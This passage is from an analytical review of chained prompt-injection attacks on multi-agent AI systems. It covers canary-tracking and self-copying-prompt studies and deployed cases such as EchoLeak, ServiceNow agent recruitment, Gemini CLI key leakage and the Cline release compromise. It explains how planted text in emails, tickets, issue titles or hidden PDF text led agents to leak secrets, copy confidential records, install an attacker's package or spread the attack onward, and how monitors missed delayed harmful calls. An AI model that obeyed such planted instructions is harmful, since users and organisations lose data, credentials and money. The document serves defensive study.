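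The open-source version of Strands still had a similar shortcut on 5 August 2026, according to The Hacker News. A contributor proposed removing it in April, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. Ingber and Ivgi said AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. The Strands Agents documentation page *Trusted Message History* warns developers that whoever writes a tool call into the latest message chooses both the tool and its arguments.

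The warning is clear, and an application that builds its own message history is not exposed. But some developers will accept a conversation history from a user's browser without reading that page. The same code also has a narrower way to resume an interrupted task, using a tool call that the agent itself stored, which suggests that Strands could support at least that use without trusting whatever the latest message contains. Removing a tool call from the end of the history is only a partial fix, because a forged tool result elsewhere in it can still mislead the model.

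The published advisories do not address whether anyone used these flaws in a real attack, and Ingber and Ivgi have not released their attack code. Vercel's fix is the strictest. Its software now accepts a call only if the tool and its input match a call the model has just made, and each authorisation works once. This prevents an outsider from inventing a tool call, but it would not protect the invoicing company from the supplier's email. Model B itself writes the payment request with the attacker's account number in it, so the authorisation would match.

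## How much of an injected instruction survives each step

The supplier's email has to pass through several steps before model B writes a payment request with the attacker's account number, and the attack can fail at any of them. An overall attack success rate doesn't show where it failed, so when the company changes its software, it might unknowingly replace the component that had been stopping the attacks.

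### The chance of a payment

Four things have to happen for the attacker to get the money. Model A has to read the email, its summary has to pass on the account number, model B has to write that number as the payee, and the payment program has to accept the request. The probability of the payment is

P(read) × P(passed on | read) × P(written as payee | passed on) × P(accepted | written as payee),

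where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor counts only the attempts that got through the earlier steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spam filter lets 90 percent of the attacker's emails through to model A. Half of model A's summaries of those emails contain the attacker's account number, and model B copies it into the payee field 80 percent of the time. The payment program accepts any well-formed request. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.36. If the program instead rejects every account that isn't in the supplier database, the last factor is 0 and the attack fails whatever the two models do.

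Halving any one factor halves the result, so the same proportional reduction has the same effect at any step. The formula covers a single email, but an attacker can send more. It also assumes a fixed order of steps. If an orchestrator can skip a step, each possible route needs its own product, and the total is the sum of those products.

The formula is exact even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each factor is measured in the same pipeline under the same attack. Suppose half of the attacker's emails contain blunt commands and half contain plausible notices. Model A passes on every notice and no commands, so its rate is 0.5. Model B is tested separately on the original mixture and also acts on every notice and no commands, so its rate is 0.5 too. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. But in the real pipeline only notices reach model B, which acts on all of them, so the true rate is 0.5.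 If model B instead acted on every command and no notices, its separate rate would still be 0.5, but the true rate would be 0.

Measured rates can depend on the setting even more than this. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the same malicious text in three places and made sure the coding agents always read it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9 percent of runs when the text was in a debugging document, 35.6 percent when it was in a log, and 93.3 percent when it came back as an error message after the agent's own request had failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 percent. A rate measured for documents in one study could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more if applied to error messages in another pipeline.

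### Tracking a marked string through two agents

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured the steps separately in 950 runs with five models. Every injected text contained a random string, called a canary, and logging software searched each tool call for it. The attacker wanted the agents to email a report to the attacker's address while also completing the user's task. Wang recorded how far the string got:

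1. Exposed: a tool returned the string to an agent.
2. Persisted: the agent wrote it to shared memory.
3. Relayed: a second agent read it from that memory.
4. Executed: it appeared in an argument of an outgoing tool call.

In the relay test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary. The second agent had access only to what the first had saved, much like model B. Both agents used the same model:

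| Model | Runs | Reached memory | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The injected string was lost only when the first agent wrote its summary. In all 19 runs where the string entered memory, it also ended up in an outgoing tool call. A test that measured only outcomes would have given the same success rates, but it couldn't have shown that the second agent never blocked the string.

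The samples are small. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 68 percent, and zero successes in 20 runs are compatible with a rate as high as 16 percent. For GPT-5-mini, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 36 percent. Every scenario also used the same kind of task, in which an agent summarised a document and emailed the result, and the injected instructions were undisguised.

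Every row of the relay table used the same pipeline, but changing the model moved the result from eight out of eight to none out of 20. These results don't support as sharp a contrast as Wang's, who argues that safety from prompt injection depends on the stages of the pipeline and not on the capability of the model. They do show at which step the models differed.

The study's counts also have problems. Wang reports that the injected text reached an agent in all "764 attacked runs", but 256 of these were clean controls, so only 508 were attacked. The study would also count an attack as successful if the agent refused the instruction but quoted the canary in its explanation. Wang checked 22 successful runs for this and found no such case, but the results by scenario contain 49 successes.

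### When the route changes the result

Wang also tested single agents and found that an attack's success could depend heavily on how the injected text reached the agent. Without defences, attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 25 percent of the time overall, but the model followed the injected text in all eight runs when a tool returned it and in none of 24 when it was already in memory at the start. GPT-4o-mini followed it every time by both routes. In a fourth scenario, the text asked the agent to raise its own privileges first, and the attack succeeded in only two of 132 runs across all models. Wang attributes this to the bluntness of the request rather than real resistance.

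Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results. That is hard to reconcile with the relay, where the second DeepSeek agent also read the text from memory and acted on it all eight times. The wording of the stored text may have mattered more than its location, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

A later set of 186 runs extended the tests to other formats, mainly PDF files, and included pairs of different models. Each row below covers three runs without defences, with the injected text visible at the end of the PDF:

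| Model that wrote to memory | Model that read from memory | Reached memory | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini acted on the text every time when DeepSeek had written it and never when GPT-4o-mini had. Wang thinks DeepSeek may have copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it and made it less explicit. If so, the canary survived even though the instruction lost much of its force, which tracking a string would not detect. The results also illustrate why the third factor in the formula has to be conditional: how readily GPT-4o-mini acts on text from memory depends on how the upstream model wrote it.

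Claude Haiku kept the string out of memory when it was the writer, but acted on it in two of three runs when it was the reader. Wang therefore recommends using a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory, and says in the conclusion that companies can do this today. Elsewhere, Wang treats the difference between writing and reading as a hypothesis, which is more appropriate given only three runs and a confidence interval from 21 to 94 percent. In the payment example, following Wang's recommendation would mean choosing model A with particular care, but that wouldn't help much against a plain announcement of new bank details.

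DeepSeek acted on tiny white text in a PDF in all three runs, as it did on visible text. A person viewing the page on a screen sees nothing unusual, but the program that extracts the text still passes it to the model. GPT-5-mini never called the function for reading PDFs, so its attack success rate of zero in this part of the study doesn't show that it can resist the attack.

### The defence tests in the same study

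Wang tried three defences, separately and together. One searched for suspicious keywords before anything entered memory. Another used a separate model to classify the agent's outgoing queries. The third was spotlighting, which marks outside text with delimiters so the model can recognise it. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the attack still succeeded every time in the web-page relay and in the single-agent test with poisoned tool results. Wang reports eight runs for each combination of model, test and defence. Spotlighting also lowered GPT-4o-mini's success at the user's task from 63 to 50 percent.

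Wang's explanation is that each defence guards a different entry point from the one the attack used. This makes sense for the classifier, which examines what the agent sends out when the hostile text is in what comes back. It doesn't explain the other failures well:

- According to the description of the experiment, spotlighting did mark tool results, which is where the text arrived.
- The keyword filter couldn't see text that the tester had placed in memory beforehand, but in the relay the first agent wrote the text to memory during the run, where the filter should have checked it.
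- In the PDF relay, the same filter stopped the attack in all 12 reported runs. Wang doesn't explain why it worked there and failed with web pages.

The reported run counts are also inconsistent. Two models, two tests and four defence conditions make 16 combinations, and eight runs of each would be 128, but the study lists only 80 text runs with a defence. These tests are therefore weak evidence about how well any of the three defences works, though they do give a good reason to check a defence on every route by which text can enter.

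To look for warning signs in the agent's behaviour, Wang measured how far each action departed from the wording of the user's task. For GPT-4o-mini, clean and attacked runs looked almost the same until the harmful email itself, which is too late to prevent it. A classifier trained on such signs did no better than chance on scenarios it hadn't seen. The time available for detection also varied. GPT-4o-mini typically made the harmful call one step after reading the text, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's whole task first and made the call up to 12 steps later. In such a run, the user receives the expected report, and a monitor that checks only whether the task was completed misses the harmful email.

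### Text the agent never reads

In Wang's tests the agent always encountered the text, but an agent may finish its work before it gets that far. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the position of the injected text. Each of 20 tasks came with three tools that the agent was supposed to use in order, such as looking up a calendar, then a contact, then a note. Rashidi added the text to the result of one tool and counted a success if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an argument of a later action. With GPT-4o-mini, the 20 runs at each position ended as follows:

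| Tool result with the injected text | Finished before reading it | Read it but didn't act on it | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 (60%) |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 (20%) |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 (10%) |

In one task, the user asked about the week's meetings. When the calendar result contained the injected text, the agent emailed the attacker. When the text was in the contact lookup result instead, the agent answered from the calendar and never looked up a contact.

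Rashidi writes the success rate as the chance that the agent reads the text multiplied by the chance that it acts on the text once read. For the second position this is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. The product has to match the measured rate because both factors come from the same runs, but splitting the rate this way shows how much each factor contributed. If the agent had acted on the text it read as often as it did at the first position, the success rate would still have fallen from 60 to 23 percent. Nearly all of the drop to 20 percent therefore came from runs in which the agent never read the text.

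Rashidi also suggests that agents become harder to redirect once they have read some harmless results. Among runs in which the agent read the injected text, the success rate fell from 12 of 18 at the first position to four of seven at the second and two of seven at the third. But the second and third positions differ by only two successes, and in one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called that position's tool first. The idea is plausible but needs a larger test. Rashidi found no successes at the fourth and fifth positions, but none of the tasks needed more than three tools.

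A late position protects an agent only if the task doesn't require it to read that far. In the four file tasks, the agent had to find a document before opening it, and attacks succeeded three times at the second position compared with twice at the first. Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. That share depends on the tasks tested, and Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker could target the second result in file tasks. Position doesn't protect the invoicing company, because model A can't summarise an email without reading it.

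No attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at any position. At the first position, the model called no tool in nine of the 20 runs, so the injected text never reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't act on the instruction. The zero rate therefore reflects both resistance and a reluctance to use tools, and that reluctance would also make the model less useful as an agent. Rashidi warns that the rate could rise in a product that requires the model to use its tools.

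### Opinions that fade along a chain

An attacker may want to change an agent's judgement without giving it an instruction. Hsu, Ku and Chen studied this in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), using 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials. In each chain, three agents in turn judged whether an official should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. All three received the same background evidence, but only the first also read ten social media comments, most of which favoured the recall. Each agent passed its stance, its confidence and its reasons to the next.

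The first agent's stance moved 0.171 towards recall compared with matching chains without the comments. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, which is 54 percent smaller than the first agent's. When every agent could read the comments, the second and third agents shifted 0.032 more on average.

The decline came from agents moving back towards what they would have concluded without the comments or an earlier agent's view. A simple model of this is

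new stance = own stance + w × (received stance − own stance),

where w is the weight given to the received view. With w below 1, the injected part shrinks at each handoff. Hsu and colleagues looked at the 366 handoffs in which the received stance differed from the receiver's own. Receivers moved back by 24 percent of the difference on average, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.76. Many didn't move at all, since receivers changed the stance in only 42 percent of these handoffs.

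The prompt probably encouraged this, because it instructed each receiver to treat the earlier view only as a reference and to form its own judgement from the evidence. A pipeline that has its second model turn the first model's output into a payment gives no such instruction.

Most of the influence came from the reasons. A slightly different measure compares each agent's judgement with the one it makes from the evidence alone. On this measure, the second and third agents shifted by 0.097 when they received everything, 0.067 when they received only the reasons, and 0.021 when they received only the stance and confidence. A fixed schema without free text would therefore have removed most of this influence, though it wouldn't stop a false account number.

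The influence was also hard to see in the text. Only 4.9 percent of the agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, and agents whose reasons repeated none still moved by 0.147. A canary would have missed this, because the comments changed the conclusion without their wording appearing in the reasons.

These results may not generalize, because Hsu and colleagues tested one political topic and chains of only three agents, with no attacker who adapted to the chain. The shift at the third agent was still statistically significant, so the chain weakened the influence but didn't remove it.

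### Why a copied instruction may persist

In Wang's relay, by contrast, every canary that entered memory reached an outgoing tool call. One explanation is that an opinion can move part of the way back, but an account number is useful only if it is exact. If each agent copies the number exactly, it stays the same however many agents pass it on.

Another explanation is that the receivers in the opinion study had evidence of their own, while Wang's second agent had only the stored summary and model B has only model A's summary. If this difference matters more, model B might resist a false account number if it could also see the supplier's existing bank details. Wang and Mannby's results suggest this, because Claude Opus 5 almost never repeated forged answers when it could read the files itself.

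Both explanations are interpretations, because neither study sent both an opinion and an instruction through the same chain, and the studies used different models and tasks. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in the PDF relay suggests that instructions can also weaken when a model rewrites them. A direct test would compare exact and paraphrased instructions, both when the receiving agent has independent evidence and when it doesn't.

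### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt is injected text that leads an agent to repeat it, or something equivalent, in output that another agent will read. Each transfer to a new agent is a hop. If every hop succeeds with the same probability p, given that the previous one did, a chain completes n hops with probability pⁿ. At 90 percent per hop, 59 percent of chains complete five hops, but at 70 percent only 17 percent do. Small losses per hop therefore matter much more in a long chain than in a two-model pipeline.

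An early demonstration, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), spread a prompt directly between models in a connected system. Another, Morris II, used email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing replies, so a hostile message could end up in outgoing mail. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Morris II's spread as limited to a single hop, ending once the assistant no longer retrieved the message.

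AgentWorm itself targeted OpenClaw, the personal agent that LivePI also tested. The attack wrote itself into a configuration file that the agent loads at every start, and it remained there after five restarts in all 90 trials. To measure spread, the researchers ran 30 chains of up to five hops for each of three routes:

| How the copy reached the next agent | Mean chain length | Success per hop |
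|---|---|---|
| An add-on package with fixed content | 4.8 | 96% |
| A web page with fixed content | 4.1 | 86% |
| A message written by the infected agent | 3.0 | 74% |

The first two routes preserved the text exactly, because each agent only had to point the next one to the same package or page. On the third route, a model rewrote the text at every hop. A coordinator's order came to read like a suggestion from a peer, and the requested changes became vaguer.

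In single-hop trials on MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model, messages written by the agent had the highest success rate, at 96 percent, and the web page had the lowest, at 66 percent. Over several hops, the order of these two reversed. The single-hop trials also required the attack to run its harmful action, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the multi-hop rates, but the first copy was clearly more persuasive than later ones. MiniMax-M2.5 was also the most compliant of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Attacks on it succeeded in 84 percent of all single-hop trials, compared with 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5, so chains on other models may well be shorter.

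### Copies that travel in shared documents

A prompt can spread between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal OpenClaw assistant that had a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact one another, but their users exchanged documents. An assistant that read a poisoned document might save the attacker's goal in memory and later write it into a new document, which another person's assistant would read.

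In the main version, infected assistants also sent their documents to a service run by the attacker, which put a clean copy of the attack into each one. The researchers tested a second version without this help, on a different model. The table gives the share of runs that reached each number of hops, counting infection from the original document as the first:

| Model | One hop | Two | Three | Four |
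|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the service | 38% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts an assistant as infected only if it kept both the attacker's goal and the instruction to pass it on, while the other rows require only the goal. Some of the gap comes from this stricter criterion and from the change of model, so the table can't show how much the service contributed. The first four rows may understate how far the attack could travel, especially for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the simulation's limits, not a failed copy, ended 65 of 69 chains.

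The study separates reading from acting on what was read, as Rashidi's does. Clean assistants adopted the attacker's goal in 69 to 100 percent of cases after reading a document that contained it, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read contained the goal. Infected assistants often left it out when they wrote something new. In the version without the service, these omissions caused more of the loss than paraphrasing did. In AgentWorm, by contrast, the researchers attributed the weaker spread of agent-written messages to rewording.

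Assistants also lost the instruction to copy the attack onward more often than they lost the goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 percent of assistants had the goal in memory at the end, but only 71 percent also had a usable version of the copying instruction. The attacker in the payment example doesn't need that instruction, because the company's pipeline carries the account number from model A to model B.

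In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, chains reached eight hops and the attack infected between 60 and 100 percent of assistants. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through others, to 22 of the 30 infections in that run. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore isn't enough if the document remains in circulation.

The researchers developed the attacks behind these rates separately for each model, using between 109 and 4,002 test jobs. They stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs reached a second hop. The workflows were synthetic, and blocking connections to unknown servers would disable the main version of the attack.

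Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would pass a malicious instruction from one to the next. The first agent received the instruction in an error message, carried out the harmful action, and wrote an equivalent instruction into a new test interface. A fresh agent, which shared no memory or conversation with the first, ran that interface and did the same for the next one. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codestral-2508 all completed the maximum of five hops, and both the action and the copy succeeded at every hop. The copies only had to keep the same meaning, so the wording may have changed. The researchers present this as proof that such a chain is feasible, not as an estimate of the success rate per hop.

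Self-copying prompts have also appeared without researchers trying to build them. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that adversarial training of its own models had produced injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls.

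## Cases in deployed products

The invoicing company is fictional, but researchers have found similar attack routes in products that real companies use. In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, text from an outsider influenced a model's output, which then controlled a browser, another agent or a shell.

| Case | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue text sent to Google's Gemini CLI project | Laboratory demonstration on a private copy |
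| Email sent to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration on a live product |
| Support ticket read by ServiceNow's agents | Demonstration on a live product, in a test configuration |
| Issue text sent to the Cline project | Laboratory demonstration, then an attack by an unknown person on the live project |

### An email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it looks for an answer. Researchers at Aim Security, a security company, used this route in an attack they called EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account:

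1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions that could plausibly be meant for its human recipient.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot writes an answer with an image in it. The image's address contains the most sensitive information in Copilot's context.
4. The browser requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

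The email got past three safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't flag it, and a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing them. The page's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the attacker's address on request. The filter and policy failures are ordinary software flaws that can be fixed in the usual ways. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because, as Ravia points out, the email could pass for ordinary instructions to an employee.

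Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to open a link, but the employee still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. Copilot retrieved the researchers' email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often it did or how often the whole attack worked.

According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft said none of them had been affected. The flaw is more accurately described as the first known demonstration that prompt injection could steal data from a production system. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" for that purpose, but they also report no sign that real attackers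 used it.

### A support ticket that recruited another agent

Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected Copilot's customers, but in ServiceNow's case the settings were the main problem. Companies use ServiceNow for tasks such as managing support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can read and change those records. AppOmni, another security company, tested two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that categorises tickets and one that can read, create and update records.

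In one test, the attacker was a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The attacker wrote a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket into the attacker's, and to find a more capable agent if it couldn't. When an administrator had the categorising agent process the ticket, that agent recruited the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

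ServiceNow's access controls would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly. But the agents acted with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, which made them confused deputies. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give the attacker's account an administrator role or to email the contents of records out of the system.

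The attack worked only if the underlying model supported discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another, and the agents were in the same team and marked as discoverable. All three were default settings for agents deployed to the same chat channel. The tools also had to be able to run without a person approving each action.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, similarly told The Hacker News (2025) that it was expected under certain default settings and wasn't a bug in the AI. That seems accurate, but it does little to justify the defaults. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know about the components that let agents find one another, so few would think to switch discovery off.

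AppOmni's article promotes its own product, which monitors agents for such attacks, so ServiceNow's confirmation of how the agents work is important as evidence from another source. That confirmation doesn't cover how often the attack succeeds, and AppOmni gives no figure for this.

### Issue text in automated build systems

Software projects often use automated jobs to test code, publish releases and sort incoming reports. On GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, these reports are called issues, and anyone with an account can open one on many public projects. Some projects now have an agent read each new issue and label or answer it. If the agent also has a shell and access to credentials, a stranger's issue can influence which commands it runs and how it uses those credentials.

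*PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes how the security company Aikido tested a chained prompt exploit on the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An automated job in the project put an issue's title and body into Gemini's prompt through environment variables. This kept the shell from interpreting the text as a command, but the model still read it. The agent could run only a few commands, mainly to view, edit and comment on issues. The job's environment also contained keys for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub.

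Aikido's issue described a broken login button and included instructions to replace the issue's text with two of the keys, which the agent followed. In a public project, anyone could then have copied the keys from the page. The agent was limited to a short list of commands, but the list allowed it to edit issues, which is enough to publish a secret when the issue is public.

Aikido ran the attack as a laboratory demonstration, on a private copy of the project with test credentials, although Google was using the same vulnerable job. Daelman presents it as the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind. Google fixed the job within four days of Aikido's report. CyberScoop quotes Daelman's warning that Gemini was "not an isolated case".

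Aikido's demonstration ended with leaked keys. Pillar Security describes an attack that starts with a public issue, passes through an agent that sorts issues, and ends with control of the whole Gemini CLI repository. The attack relied on a separate flaw in Gemini CLI. Control of the repository would be more dangerous than a leaked key because an attacker could alter software that many developers install.

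Whether a stranger can start such an attack also depends on the project's settings. Daelman notes that the standard GitHub integrations for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the project. Developers can remove this restriction, though for Codex they would also have to weaken another safety setting. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that malicious instructions in someone else's code could make Claude Code or Codex run an attacker's program, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

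### The unauthorised Cline release

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a job in which Claude read new issues from any GitHub user and could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed that an issue's title was enough to take control of the agent. His title imitated a tool error, as in the attacks by Triedman and colleagues, and asked the agent to install a package first. In a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The package then ran its own installation script, which Claude had no chance to inspect.

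That script couldn't change Cline's code because the job had only read access to it. But the job shared a cache (stored files that speed up later runs) with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker could put altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them, and steal the credentials it used to publish software. Khan reproduced the first step in his copy and worked out the rest from Cline's configuration and his earlier research.

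Cline's response allowed a problem that it already knew about to become an incident:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, and gets no substantive reply to this or later messages |
| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue with a malicious title on the live project |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the job within 30 minutes |
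| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working credentials for publishing Cline's software, and Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses a credential that Cline had missed to publish an unauthorised version |

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that Cline had deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool installed OpenClaw, the personal agent, on the user's computer but was otherwise the same as the previous version. It was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may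 have received it. Cline has since stopped using an agent to handle issues and no longer uses long-lived npm credentials.

It is less certain that prompt injection gave the attacker the credential. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have stolen it this way but gives no record of the theft. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence. Bargury recovered the January issue from an archive and found that its title closely followed one of Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the project. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. Prompt injection is therefore the likely route, but Bargury couldn't recover the attacker's script. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the flaw.

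The attacker's motive is also unclear. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the same account had recently tested a project that invited people to look for flaws. Still, the attacker had no permission to publish the software or install OpenClaw on users' computers.

### Evidence of use by criminals

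The Cline incident is the clearest case here of an attack outside research, but it isn't good evidence that criminals profit from chained exploits. To establish that, investigators would need to show that the attacker's text reached a model, the model's output caused the harmful action, and a victim lost something. Most of the evidence shows only some of these things.

Criminals appear to be selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Proofpoint found such tools under development and for sale on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

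Injected instructions also appear on public websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes cases the team observed outside research. OffSeq's summary of the findings, *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, lists 22 techniques for planting instructions and aims ranging from minor disruption to destroying data. One page targeted an AI system that reviews advertisements. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes similar text found by the security company Forcepoint, including instructions to send users to particular addresses. These pages are evidence of real attempts, but only the records of an agent that visited them could show whether it obeyed.

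The most direct report of a financial loss from a chained exploit involves xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that can transfer cryptocurrency. In May 2026, someone reportedly posted an encoded message on X and got Grok to decode it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, which then transferred the money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. If the reports are right, this was a chained exploit in its simplest form, because Bankrbot carried out Grok's output directly as a command.

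The evidence for the Grok wallet theft is weaker than for the other cases. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on other people's descriptions because the original message had been deleted, and the OECD's entry is a machine-written summary. Without a first-hand account, the theft is plausible but unconfirmed.

### How exact the control was

In all four well-documented cases, the attacker needed the model to reproduce only a few short details exactly:

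| Case | What had to be exact | What could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The address of the attacker's server | The information leaked and the rest of the answer |
| ServiceNow | The two ticket numbers and the field to copy | Which agent did the copying |
| Gemini CLI | The issue to edit and the names of the keys | Any other text in the issue |
| Cline | The reference to the attacker's package | The rest of the shell command |

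In Cline's case, the model wrote a reference that included a 40-character identifier, which current models can usually copy. The package installer then fetched the attacker's code, so the model never had to reproduce a long program.

In Khan's log, Claude reproduced the package reference but apparently added its own ending to the command to shorten the output. The attack would therefore have failed an exact-match test, even though the attacker's code ran.

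In the Copilot and Gemini CLI attacks, the attacker couldn't specify the whole argument in advance because it had to contain a secret they didn't know. The Gemini attacker could still name the keys they wanted, but the Copilot attacker had to let the model decide what was most sensitive. The Copilot attacker therefore had much more precise control over where the data went than over what they received.

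The ServiceNow attack required the most exact values, but they weren't hard to obtain. The attacker knew the number of their own ticket, and the confidential ticket in the test had the number just before it. The planted text also included an instruction to finish categorising the ticket afterwards, which would give the administrator less reason to be suspicious. Khan's test title likewise included a request for Claude to carry on with the issue.

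### Why published cases can't be counted as a rate

Whether a flaw becomes public depends partly on how the vendor classifies it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number, while ServiceNow said the behaviour reported in its product was intended and changed its documentation. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub each paid the researcher Aonan Guan for finding an attack through GitHub text but issued no CVE numbers or advisories. A count based only on CVE entries would therefore omit these three cases.

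Researchers also withhold the names of affected companies. Aikido says its findings affect at least five Fortune 500 companies, but identifies only Google's project in detail. Rein Security reported that outsiders could run code through a major retailer's shopping assistant, but withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the retailer still hadn't fixed the flaws on 16 July 2026, four months after Rein reported them. Withholding the name may protect the retailer's customers, but it means other researchers can't check the claim.

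The number of stages in that case is also a doubtful measure of the attack, because Rein's fifth stage, the discovery of exposed Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic, doesn't seem to depend on the earlier ones. News reports can blur such distinctions further. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, treats four attacks from July 2026 as examples of one flaw. In one of them, though, a browser extension forged a user's click to start a built-in task in Claude for Chrome. The attacker didn't have to influence any model's output first, so this isn't a chained exploit, even though Claude ended up reading the user's email.

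Selective publication can also make attacks look more common or reliable than they are. Security companies choose which products to test and have little reason to publish failures, and several of the companies behind these cases sell defences. None of the four cases includes a success rate based on a stated number of attempts or a count of similar products that resisted the attack.

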